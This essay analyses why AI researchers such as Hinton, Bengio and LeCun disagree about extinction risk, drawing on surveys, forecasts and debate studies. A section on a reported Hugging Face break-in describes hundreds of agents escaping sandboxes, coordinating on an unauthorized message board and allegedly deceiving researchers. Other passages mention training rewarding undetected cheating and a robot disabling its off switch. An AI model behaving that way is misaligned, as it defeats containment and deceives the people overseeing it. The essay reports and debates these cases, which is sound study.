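Causal premises and forecasts together account for about two-thirds of the roots, and definitions make up a small share. The 95% interval for each of the four differences from the baseline excludes zero.

Factual disagreements would probably fall below this baseline in almost any debate, because people often mention facts as background that they expect nobody to dispute. They did so in all three debates that the researchers examined, and causal premises were above it in all three. The result for forecasts is more informative. People who argue about existential risk disagree unusually often about what will happen, whereas forecasts were not overrepresented in the debate about human relationships.

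### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One of the pairs sets LeCun against Yampolskiy, who doubts that lasting control is possible. The models found seven clashes between them, three of which they classed as roots:

- Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Can many good AIs make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (causal)
- People have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Does that record apply to a disaster that allows no second chance? (factual)

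According to the models, the other four disagreements all depend on whether progress will be gradual. One is whether engineers can guarantee that an AI will obey. Another is whether safe AI is more like a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine, which nobody can build.

It seems doubtful that so much depends on the pace of progress. A guardrail can have a loophole even if the technology develops slowly, so the two men could agree on the pace and still disagree about guardrails. The questions about good AIs and past countermeasures also seem to be one disagreement, because Yampolskiy argues from the same premise on both, that an existential disaster can't be undone.

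Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal stories that guests told. Twelve speakers described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans. Among the optimists, ten saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and some argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people, not evolution, design it. The researchers describe the underlying question as design against emergence, that is, whether makers can anticipate what AI does or whether its abilities and failures exceed their foresight. This distinction fits the laureates well, since LeCun talks about objectives that engineers write, while Hinton and Bengio talk about what training produces without anyone writing it.

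The method covers only the reasons people gave on one podcast, which may not be why they hold their views. It also pairs guests who never spoke to each other and sometimes appeared years apart. In a real conversation, they might have conceded points or found new disagreements. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to infer at least one supporting premise that the guest never stated. Speakers left values unstated more often than any other type of premise, so a conflict over values would be the easiest to miss.

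Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They checked whether the models had captured each guest's reasoning, but not whether the models had correctly identified the clashes between guests. The 9,182 pairs also come from only 193 conclusions, so the number of pairs makes the evidence look larger than it is, although the researchers allowed for this in their margins of error.

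### Eight weeks of discussion

People who spend weeks talking have more chance to bring out unstated values. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such an experiment from April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

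Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and forecast the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no world economy, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and fairly prosperous would not have counted.

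| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The ratio between the two groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophe fell from 250 to about 170. The discussion caused little of this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

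The groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, how well society would respond, and how long AI would take to go far beyond what the institute called powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive doesn't explain the gap, and neither does misunderstanding, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Koçak and colleagues take these disagreements as support for their own finding that people disagree about causes and forecasts more than about morals.

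Some of the sceptics also took the risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics' median forecast was a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm in that time, such as halving the population or making most people's lives miserable, and the concerned group's was 40%.

LeCun only partly resembles these sceptics. They expected human-level AI to take centuries, while in 2023 he thought it was years to decades away. His comparison with an asteroid also implies a risk of at most one in a million per century, more than a thousand times lower than their 0.12%. He must therefore be much more confident than they were that people will stay in control.

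The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but said real demonstrations would shift their views. The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several steps.

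### How they can agree on superintelligence and still differ a thousandfold

A simple calculation shows how the two camps can share a premise and still end up far apart. The numbers are made up for illustration and belong to none of the laureates. The chance that people permanently lose control to a superhuman AI is

P(superhuman AI arrives) × P(it conflicts with people) × P(nobody can stop it),

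where each step assumes that the one before it has happened. A worried person might say 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.35, which is about 16%. A confident one might say 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is about 0.01%. They agree completely that superhuman AI is coming, and their answers differ by a factor of 1,750.

A disagreement about whether superhuman AI is possible could hardly explain such a large gap. If the confident person accepted the worried person's second and third numbers, he would have to put the chance of superhuman AI at about one in 2,000 to reach 0.01%. LeCun expects such machines, so his low estimate has to come from the other two steps. He thinks designed objectives would make conflict unlikely, and that guardrails and other AIs would stop the machine if conflict happened anyway. Hinton's argument about subgoals is mostly a reason to expect conflict. Bengio's arguments about loopholes and hidden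 cheating are reasons to expect both conflict and a failure to stop the machine.

For extinction to happen, an AI that nobody can stop would also have to kill everyone. If the worried person puts the chance of that at 30%, the 16% chance of an unstoppable AI becomes about a 5% chance of extinction. Some of the apparent disagreement between people who quote a p(doom) may arise because some of them leave this step out.

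Asking for a single number is also a problem. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The answer could reasonably be 1/6 if the question is how confident to be that a star will come up, but 4/6 if the question is whether one *could* come up. CSET argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and suggests reporting both figures, as "belief" and "plausibility".

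This may describe part of the disagreement between Bengio and LeCun. Bengio starts from what nobody can rule out, which is closer to 4/6, while LeCun wants to see a design before he worries, which is closer to 1/6. If so, they could agree about everything that is known and still give very different estimates, because they treat the unknown sides of the die differently.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

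The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave both camps the same real event to interpret. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to find and exploit security flaws. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and pursued goals they couldn't have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

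LeCun told Forlini that he blames the leaky sandboxes rather than the agents, which did what their makers asked. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, made a similar point in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thought the agent had cheated rather than gone rogue, because "it was asked to do something, and it did it". But he was speaking in July about a single agent, five weeks before METR described how hundreds of agents had worked together.

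Hinton starts from the same instruction. In an interview with *The Atlantic* that Ma summarizes, he said the agents' task was to work out how to exploit a software flaw. Their doing what people asked doesn't reassure him. He worries because they also figured out how to collaborate and, by his account, conspired to deceive the researchers about what they had done.

In his September blog post, Bengio writes that training may reward AI agents for cheating undetected. If he is right, a stronger sandbox would contain these agents for a while but wouldn't change what they had learned to do.

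The three men disagree about what would happen with better sandboxes and more capable agents, which is a causal question and a forecast. They hardly disagree about what did happen. LeCun can accept that the agents cooperated, and Hinton can accept that the sandbox leaked.

LeCun's reading is plausible for this incident, but it fits poorly with his 2019 argument that only an unbelievably stupid designer would leave out the safeguards. He now says that some of the world's leading AI laboratories don't understand basic cybersecurity. He could reply that these agents were far from superintelligent and that engineers will take more care when the stakes are higher. But Bengio had warned in the same 2019 Facebook thread that "humans can easily do stupid things", and asked how anyone could guarantee that nobody would.

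Ma reports that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed more hacks by its agents, some of them after it had added extra safeguards. Hinton's side can take this as a sign that containment doesn't hold, and LeCun's side as a sign that OpenAI is still bad at it. A fairer test would use sandboxes that independent security experts had approved in advance. If increasingly capable agents kept escaping from those, it would be much harder to blame bad engineering.

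## Does working in industry or academia explain the split?

The three men's different employers are one simple explanation for their different readings of the Hugging Face break-in, but this explanation fits their whole careers much less well than their jobs in the summer of 2023. That summer LeCun worked for Meta, Bengio was a professor, and Hinton had just left Google, which fits fairly well with the sector explanation, the idea that working in industry or academia accounts for a researcher's view of AI risk. The largest survey of AI researchers also shows no gap between the sectors in the typical estimate of extinction risk.

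### Four explanations that disagree about who should worry

The sector explanation comes in at least four versions:

- Complacency: people whose salaries depend on AI play down its dangers, so industry researchers should worry less than academics.
- Hype: companies exaggerate the danger, either because a product that might end the world sounds impressive or because strict rules would keep out smaller competitors. Industry should therefore sound more worried.
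- Inside knowledge: people at the leading companies see the newest models first, so they should worry more, and sincerely.
- Academic scepticism: professors build their reputations by finding faults in big claims, so they should worry less.

The complacency explanation predicts that academics will be more worried than people in industry, while the other three predict the opposite. Each camp tends to pick the explanation that discredits its opponents. Hinton used the complacency explanation against Jensen Huang, and Andrew Ng used the hype explanation against the big technology companies.

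Four explanations based on workplace can together account for any researcher's view of extinction risk: a worried professor is free of company money, an unworried professor is being sceptical, a worried engineer has seen something alarming, and an unworried engineer has a salary to protect. The three laureates' cases are informative only if each explanation is checked separately against the dates of their jobs and public statements.

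### Three careers

All three men have worked on both sides.

| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Toronto since 1987, apart from three years in London; now emeritus | Google, March 2013 to April 2023 |
| Bengio | Montreal since 1993 | Co-founder of Element AI, 2016 to 2020 |
| LeCun | New York University since 2003 | Bell Labs, AT&T and NEC, 1988 to 2003; Facebook, later Meta, December 2013 to the end of 2025; AMI Labs since then |

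Hinton joined Google when it bought a small company he had founded with two of his students, then divided his time between Google and the university. In November 2020, the American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI tools for businesses. LeCun kept his professorship in New York throughout his twelve years at Facebook and Meta.

### Does company money explain LeCun?

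Describing the laureates as two worried academics and one unworried company man fits the complacency explanation, but it leaves out Hinton's ten years at Google. He became worried in February 2023, when Google was still paying him, and left about two months later. A defender of the explanation could answer that he was 75 and close to retirement, with little left to lose. But LeCun, with a Turing Award and a university chair, could also have changed his mind without losing much.

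Working for Google kept Hinton from signing the pause letter, so a missing signature from a company employee is poor evidence of what that person believes. But LeCun has argued his case so often and so forcefully that it would be odd if he didn't believe it.

The timing of Bengio's change of mind doesn't fit complacency well either. If his stake in Element AI had been keeping him from changing his mind, he should have done so soon after the company was sold in 2020, but it took him more than two years.

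The heads of AI companies are a further problem for the complacency explanation. Nobody has more money at stake, yet the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement. Their signatures fit the hype explanation better, but OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 the following year, which would be odd if it wanted strict rules. Executives can support a one-sentence warning that requires nothing of their companies and still oppose a law that does, so we can't tell from the signatures what these executives believe. The signatures do show that people can run an AI company and still call AI an extinction risk.

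LeCun's departure from Meta provided another test. He had dismissed extinction risk since at least 2019, and if his salary had been the reason, he should have softened once it stopped. In October 2026, more than nine months after leaving, he was as dismissive as ever. The test is imperfect because AMI Labs gives him a new commercial stake. The company needs investors and the freedom to build more capable machines, and a ban on superintelligence could take away both.

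LeCun's stake in AMI Labs doesn't clearly give him a financial reason to play down extinction risk, though. The company competes with sellers of large language models, so he could profit from telling customers that those models might kill them and that they should buy his controllable world models instead. He does say that LLMs are hard to constrain, but he tells people not to fear extinction from them.

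The complacency explanation fits slightly better if we count years in industry instead of comparing job titles. By May 2023 LeCun had spent almost 25 years working for companies, Hinton ten, and Bengio about five, if Element AI and a short spell at Bell Labs count. LeCun was also the least worried of the three. But Hinton had spent about twice as long in industry as Bengio and was no less worried. With only three people and several ways to measure exposure to industry, one of the measures is likely to match their levels of worry by chance.

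The other three versions of this explanation are no better. Hype can't explain Hinton's or Bengio's warnings, because neither man worked for an AI company when he signed the extinction statement. Inside knowledge could partly explain Hinton's view, since he had spent a decade at Google. But he changed his mind because of an argument about how identical copies of a network share what they learn, which an outsider could have worked out. Bengio reached a similar conclusion within weeks without access to any company's secrets, and LeCun ran research at a leading company for years without seeing anything that alarmed him. Academic scepticism is the weakest explanation, because the two laureates who worry are the ones who have spent most of their working lives at universities.

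### How little three people can prove

Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence. Suppose that 60% of academics and 40% of industry researchers worry about extinction. The chance that two academics both worry and one industry researcher doesn't is then

0.6 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.216.

If sector makes no difference and half of all researchers worry, the chance of the same pattern is 0.5³, or 0.125. The pattern is therefore about 1.7 times as likely if the sector effect exists (0.216 / 0.125). Someone who considered the effect as likely as not before looking at the laureates should raise their probability for it from 50% to about 63%.

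If Hinton counts as an industry researcher, the pattern is one worried academic, one worried industry researcher and one unworried industry researcher. The probability of that pattern is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.144, so the ratio drops to 1.15. The same person would then move from 50% to only 54%.

The table also gives the ratios if LeCun counts as an academic because of his chair in New York, and if the sector effect is much stronger. A ratio below 1 is evidence against the effect.

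| How the men are counted | If 60% of academics and 40% of industry worry | If 90% of academics and 10% of industry worry |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton academic, LeCun industry | 1.73 | 5.83 |
| Both industry | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Hinton industry, LeCun academic | 0.77 | 0.07 |

Bengio counts as an academic in every row. The laureates are good evidence for a strong sector effect in the top row and very good evidence against it in the bottom row. The only difference is which job the calculation uses for Hinton and LeCun, who have each worked in both sectors. The three also aren't a random sample, since people ask about them precisely because they disagree.

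A survey would need about 100 people from each sector to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 60% versus 40% at the usual 5% significance level.

### A survey with few people from industry

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for five of the statements.

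| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

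Industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, as the complacency explanation predicts, but there were very few of them. Field gives their share as 16.3%, or about 18 of the 111 respondents. The averages in the industry column fit a count of 14 better, because each is a whole number divided by 14. With either count, the gap of 0.30 is roughly one standard error, about what chance alone would typically produce.

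The two groups also don't differ in a consistent direction. People in industry were less inclined than academics to say that AGI is too far away to worry about, or that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, so on these points they sound slightly more worried.

Safety researchers differ from everyone else far more than industry researchers differ from academics. They averaged 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, and although there were only seven or eight of them, their difference from the other respondents is too large to put down to chance. But most of them came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship programme that also funded the survey. People who think the risks are overstated rarely apply for such a fellowship, so the gap probably reflects who chooses safety work more than any effect the work has on their views.

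Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some 20 LinkedIn contacts. Only about one in ten replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. One year of professional experience was enough to qualify, so an "industry" respondent could be a junior engineer whose position has little in common with LeCun's at Meta.

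### Are the sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field proposes instead that many sceptics doubt the risks because they don't know the research on AI safety. One term in the survey was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, compared with 70% of academics. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated.

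That correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (the square of −0.23 is about 0.05). Another comparison shows a bigger difference. Of the respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

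The cause could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, in some cases Stuart Russell's summary of the danger, and their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the passage might have had more effect, though respondents spent only five minutes reading.

An hour of discussion had more effect on newcomers than on self-described experts. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares presented his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. But the audience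 had chosen to attend, and they answered the second poll straight after the talk. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject didn't give significantly higher estimates than people who knew less.

Some sceptics may doubt the risk because they don't know the arguments for it, but LeCun knows the argument about instrumental subgoals well and thinks it is wrong, as his 2019 exchange with Russell showed.

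Many AI researchers make the opposite accusation, that people worried about AI risk don't understand AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 671 researchers to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Misunderstanding can't explain the concerns of Hinton and Bengio, who invented some of the methods that the research depends on, though it may explain those of the general public.

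### The same median in both sectors

The question about misunderstandings was part of a much larger survey, for which Grace and colleagues collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. Bengio was one of them. The researchers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which includes a loss of control that leaves people alive. The median answer was 5% both among academics and in industry.

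Respondents also answered a separate question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those in both sectors again gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Industry respondents gave a median of 12.75% to extremely good outcomes, and academics gave 10%. If working for a company makes people more optimistic, it seems to make them expect extremely good outcomes slightly more, but not to make them worry less about extremely bad ones.

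This is the best available evidence on sector and extinction risk, and it counts against large complacency or inside-knowledge effects, though it doesn't rule out smaller ones. People tend to answer in round numbers, so two groups can have the same median even when their views differ. If 35% of one group and 49% of another gave answers of 10% or more, both medians could still be 5%. Only 15% of the people contacted took part. "Industry" also included anyone who publishes papers and works for a company, so the comparison is weak evidence about the few companies that build the most powerful models.

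People's answers differed more by how much they had thought about the question than by where they worked. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. This may be because worried people spend more time thinking about the subject, as Grace and colleagues point out about a similar result.

### Pessimists on a podcast

Koçak and colleagues provide the best statistical support for the complacency explanation. They also tested whether the podcast guests' professions predicted their attitudes, using 3,215 ratings of guests' conclusions as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. After allowing for topic, gender and date, they found that academics were more often pessimistic than company leaders, technical staff in industry, and people with careers in both sectors.

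The differences are fairly large. For example, if academics' conclusions were 45% pessimistic, 35% optimistic and 20% neutral, the regression would imply that the pessimistic share was about 25% for company leaders, 26% for technical staff and 30% for people with mixed careers.

But these figures cover everything the guests said about AI's effects, including jobs, bias, surveillance and misinformation. Only 209 of the 3,215 ratings, or less than 7%, concern extinction and other existential risks. An academic who condemns biased hiring software but dismisses the risk of extinction would still add to academia's pessimism. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, fiercely criticizes AI companies but regards talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that are already happening. Controlling for topic corrects for academics choosing gloomier subjects, but it doesn't show whether they are also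 gloomier about extinction.

### Do jobs shape beliefs, or beliefs choose jobs?

Interviews with researchers suggest a gap in the opposite direction. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could speed up its own development by doing AI research. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical that progress would become explosive.

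Their reasons included three of the four versions of the sector explanation: academic scepticism, inside knowledge and hype. One professor said that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and a doctoral student said that people who raise the subject there risk being seen as crackpots. A former company researcher described watching the arguments against fast progress turn out false, year after year. The sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

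These accounts are useful for understanding how a sector might influence people, but they come from only 25 participants, including nine academics, seven current employees of leading companies and four former ones. The researchers had invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. The study was also about the automation of AI research, which someone can both expect soon and look forward to. Field and colleagues counted Meta among the five leading companies, so in 2025 LeCun would have belonged to the group that mostly saw a clear path, although he thinks that path leads nowhere near human-level AI.

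Some of the company researchers mentioned that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the leading laboratories. That could produce a gap between the sectors even if no job changed anybody's mind. Suppose 50 of 100 academics expect superhuman AI soon, and 20 of these believers and five of the others move to companies. Believers then make up 80% of the company group (20 of 25) and 40% of the remaining academics (30 of 75). An outsider who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that company work makes people believe in superhuman AI, or that universities make them doubt it.

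The laureates' latest moves look like this kind of selection, because each man formed his view first and then changed jobs to act on it. Hinton became worried and then left Google. Bengio changed his mind in early 2023 and launched LawZero in 2025. LeCun published his design for a machine with a world model in 2022 and left Meta three years later to build one.

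## Does research programme explain the split?

LeCun and Bengio have each started an organisation to build the kind of machine they believe in, so their research programmes might explain their views of extinction risk better than their employers do. If so, a scientist who thinks today's methods lead to human-level AI will worry sooner than one who favours another method. This fits when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. It fits LeCun less well, because other researchers doubt large language models about as much as he does and still take the danger seriously.

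A researcher's commitment to a method mostly affects when they expect trouble. Suppose two researchers both think that human-level AI would bring a 10% chance of extinction. One works on LLMs and sees an 80% chance that human-level AI will arrive within ten years, while the other works on something else and sees a 20% chance. The first then sees an 8% chance that human-level AI will arrive within ten years and eventually cause extinction, and the second sees a 2% chance. If both are sure that human-level AI will arrive eventually, they agree that the overall risk is 10%.

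### From a thesis exam to a joint lecture

Hinton met LeCun at a conference in Paris in 1985 and later became the external adviser on his thesis. After a postdoctoral year with Hinton, LeCun worked with Bengio on computer vision at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. Most computer scientists still thought neural networks were a dead end and preferred to write human expertise into complicated rules, according to BloombergQuint's *Three ‘Godfathers of Deep Learning’ Selected for Turing Award*. All three laureates also joined a Canadian research programme called Learning in Machines and Brains, GeekWire reported.

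In 2015 they reviewed the whole field together in the journal *Nature*. Six years later they published their Turing lecture as a joint article, and in it they listed what deep learning still lacked. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, accepted that networks improve when engineers make them bigger. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2, with 1.5 billion. But they also wrote that deep learning had "fundamental deficiencies" that scaling alone could not overcome, and they compared it with people in three respects:

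- Networks need far more examples or trials than people do to learn a new task.
- They cope badly when conditions differ from those in their training data, whereas people adapt quickly.
- They are best at perception and other things people do without effort. Tasks that need a deliberate series of steps were "still in its infancy" as an area of research.

The 2021 article, which Hinton and Bengio co-authored with LeCun, also contains the argument about learning to drive that LeCun now uses against LLMs.

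None of the three was warning about extinction at the time, as the research-programme explanation predicts for people who think important pieces are missing. But because of the word "alone", they could change their minds without contradicting themselves. Besides making networks bigger, companies now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing, which addresses the third gap.

### Three ways to fill the gaps

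The article's citations show where each man was looking for the missing pieces. Hinton had worked on "capsules", groups of neurons that together represent an object and its position, and on "fast weights", connections that change and fade quickly, serving as a short-term memory. Bengio was interested in how networks could discover cause and effect, and how they could recombine what they had learned to handle something new, as a person does in the article's example of imagining driving on the moon.

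LeCun's programme starts from a difference between text and video. A model that predicts the next word can give a probability to each of the roughly 50,000 words and word pieces it knows. Nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video. Even a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The article calls representing all the plausible continuations of a video "essentially an unsolved problem".

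One way around it is to train a network to score continuations instead of listing them. The network takes a clip X and a proposed continuation Y, and computes a number, E(X, Y), which is low if the two go together and high if they don't. If X shows a glass sliding off a table, E should be low for a frame in which the glass is falling and high for one in which it hangs in the air. Training also needs bad continuations, and there are far too many to try them all. The article describes several ways to choose useful bad continuations, and some newer methods that don't need any. LeCun's world models grew out of this work.

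Within months of ChatGPT's release, Hinton had come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains, and he now expects them to improve steadily. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would improve again the following year and be able to "replace many other jobs" (Ma, 2025). Bengio wrote in a Canadian newspaper in 2023 that his "apprehension steadily grew" as ChatGPT and similar models advanced greatly, according to VentureBeat. LeCun thinks the gaps remain. In January 2026 he warned that the industry's focus on LLMs was leading it towards a "dead end", in an interview summarised by his university (NYU, 2026).

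Hinton and Bengio raised their estimates of the danger at about the time they raised their estimates of what current methods could do, and LeCun raised neither. This is the best evidence that research programme explains the split, but it comes from the same three people whose disagreement is in question.

### Sutskever agrees with LeCun about LLMs

Ilya Sutskever is a better test. He studied under Hinton and was later chief scientist at OpenAI while it scaled up the GPT models. In 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which describes building safe superintelligence as "the most important technical problem of our time" (Fortune, 2024).

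Sutskever no longer believes that scaling will be enough. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career, because she can apply what she learned to other things. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. The large improvements in LLMs since then are therefore compatible with his view.

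He even discussed LeCun's point about learning to drive. He thought evolution might explain how people do it, since our ancestors needed good eyesight for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively few examples, and evolution can't have prepared them for that. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, which machines could probably acquire too.

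Sutskever expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a machine that learns as well as a person. LeCun says it will take "much longer" than two or three years, so their forecasts may hardly differ. But Sutskever thinks such a machine would be dangerous whatever method produces it. "The whole problem is the power," he told Patel, and he would like a way to cap the power of the strongest systems.

Patel gave a reason why a new method might not make AI safer. Copies of a human-like learner could each learn a different job and then merge what they had learned. This is close to Hinton's argument about identical copies, and it applies to almost any learning machine that runs on digital chips, including one with a world model.

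### Six researchers and a table

Stuart Russell also doubts current methods and worries about extinction risk. He signed the 2023 extinction statement, and he told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the benefits of conventional scaling had levelled off. His example of a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee doesn't depend on how the robot was built, only on its having an objective and an off switch.

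Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is much closer to LeCun. In 2025 he argued that humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands well by watching videos, because videos contain no information about touch. In a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI, he wrote that superintelligence wouldn't take people by surprise, since they would already have lived with many machines that were less intelligent.

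Andrew Ng dismissed the danger in 2023, when he wrote that his greatest fear was that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would lead to rules that crush innovation, VentureBeat reported. He has also said that human-level AI is decades away. Someone could believe that and still expect today's methods to get there eventually, so his place in the table is uncertain.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, is hard to place for a different reason. He clearly rejects extinction by 2030, but his statements leave open what he thinks about the risk by 2060. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon told Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about that scenario in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", but he also wrote that there were "many real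 risks" and defended Coxon against personal attacks. A day earlier, in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), he had passed on warnings from Coxon and Tao, a mathematician. He had also signed the pause letter in 2023.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is the oddest case. He thinks LLMs start "in the wrong place" because they imitate people instead of pursuing goals and learning from what happens. Yet in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he called it inevitable that AI, or people enhanced by it, will succeed humanity as it is now. He argued that nobody speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power over time.

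Hinton could agree with nearly all of that. Sutton feels differently about it and encourages people to see the machines as offspring and be proud of them. He accepts that outcomes could be bad. When an interviewer asked him in 2026 whether success would make humans irrelevant, he answered, "I don't think that's true at all" (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). He expects much of what Hinton would call a loss of control but doesn't consider it a catastrophe.

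None of these six clearly expects current methods to be enough, so a fair test needs some people who do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned about extinction, expects superintelligence in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). That leaves little time to replace today's methods with entirely different ones. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, by contrast, co-wrote two essays in 2023, one arguing that general intelligence had already arrived with the leading LLMs and another calling AI's existential risk an illusion. His three co-authors on the second essay worked at Mila, the institute Bengio founded.

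| | Thinks extinction risk is serious | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Expects current methods to reach human-level AI | Kokotajlo | Agüera y Arcas |
| Doubts that they will | Sutskever, Russell | Brooks; Ng (unclear on method); Marcus and Sutton (both unclear on risk) |

Choice of method doesn't settle whether someone worries about extinction. The top right and bottom left boxes both have people in them, so doubting LLMs is neither necessary nor sufficient for being unworried. The eight people were hand-picked, so they can't show how common each combination is.

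Researchers' methods do seem to affect how urgent they think the problem is. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence within about a year, while Sutskever allowed for up to twenty years. Patel's summary of Kokotajlo's November 2026 debate with the researcher Ege Erdil also separates the question of timing from the question of how well future AIs would treat people. The two disagreed on both, but mainly on how likely AI is to surpass every human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

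### Which came first, the method or the worry?

Even where a laureate's research programme matches his view of risk, either could have caused the other, or an older belief could have caused both. The dates suggest a different answer for each laureate.

Hinton's research led to his concern about extinction risk, because the weakness of the analog hardware he was designing persuaded him. Someone who had never tried to build an analog alternative might not have noticed what digital networks gain by sharing weights.

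Bengio's worry changed his research. He became alarmed in early 2023 and published the design for Scientist AI two years later. The design reused some of his earlier interests, since a system that looks for theories to explain its data resembles the cause-discovering networks he had wanted in 2021. His earlier research probably influenced the kind of solution he looked for, though it may not have made him worry.

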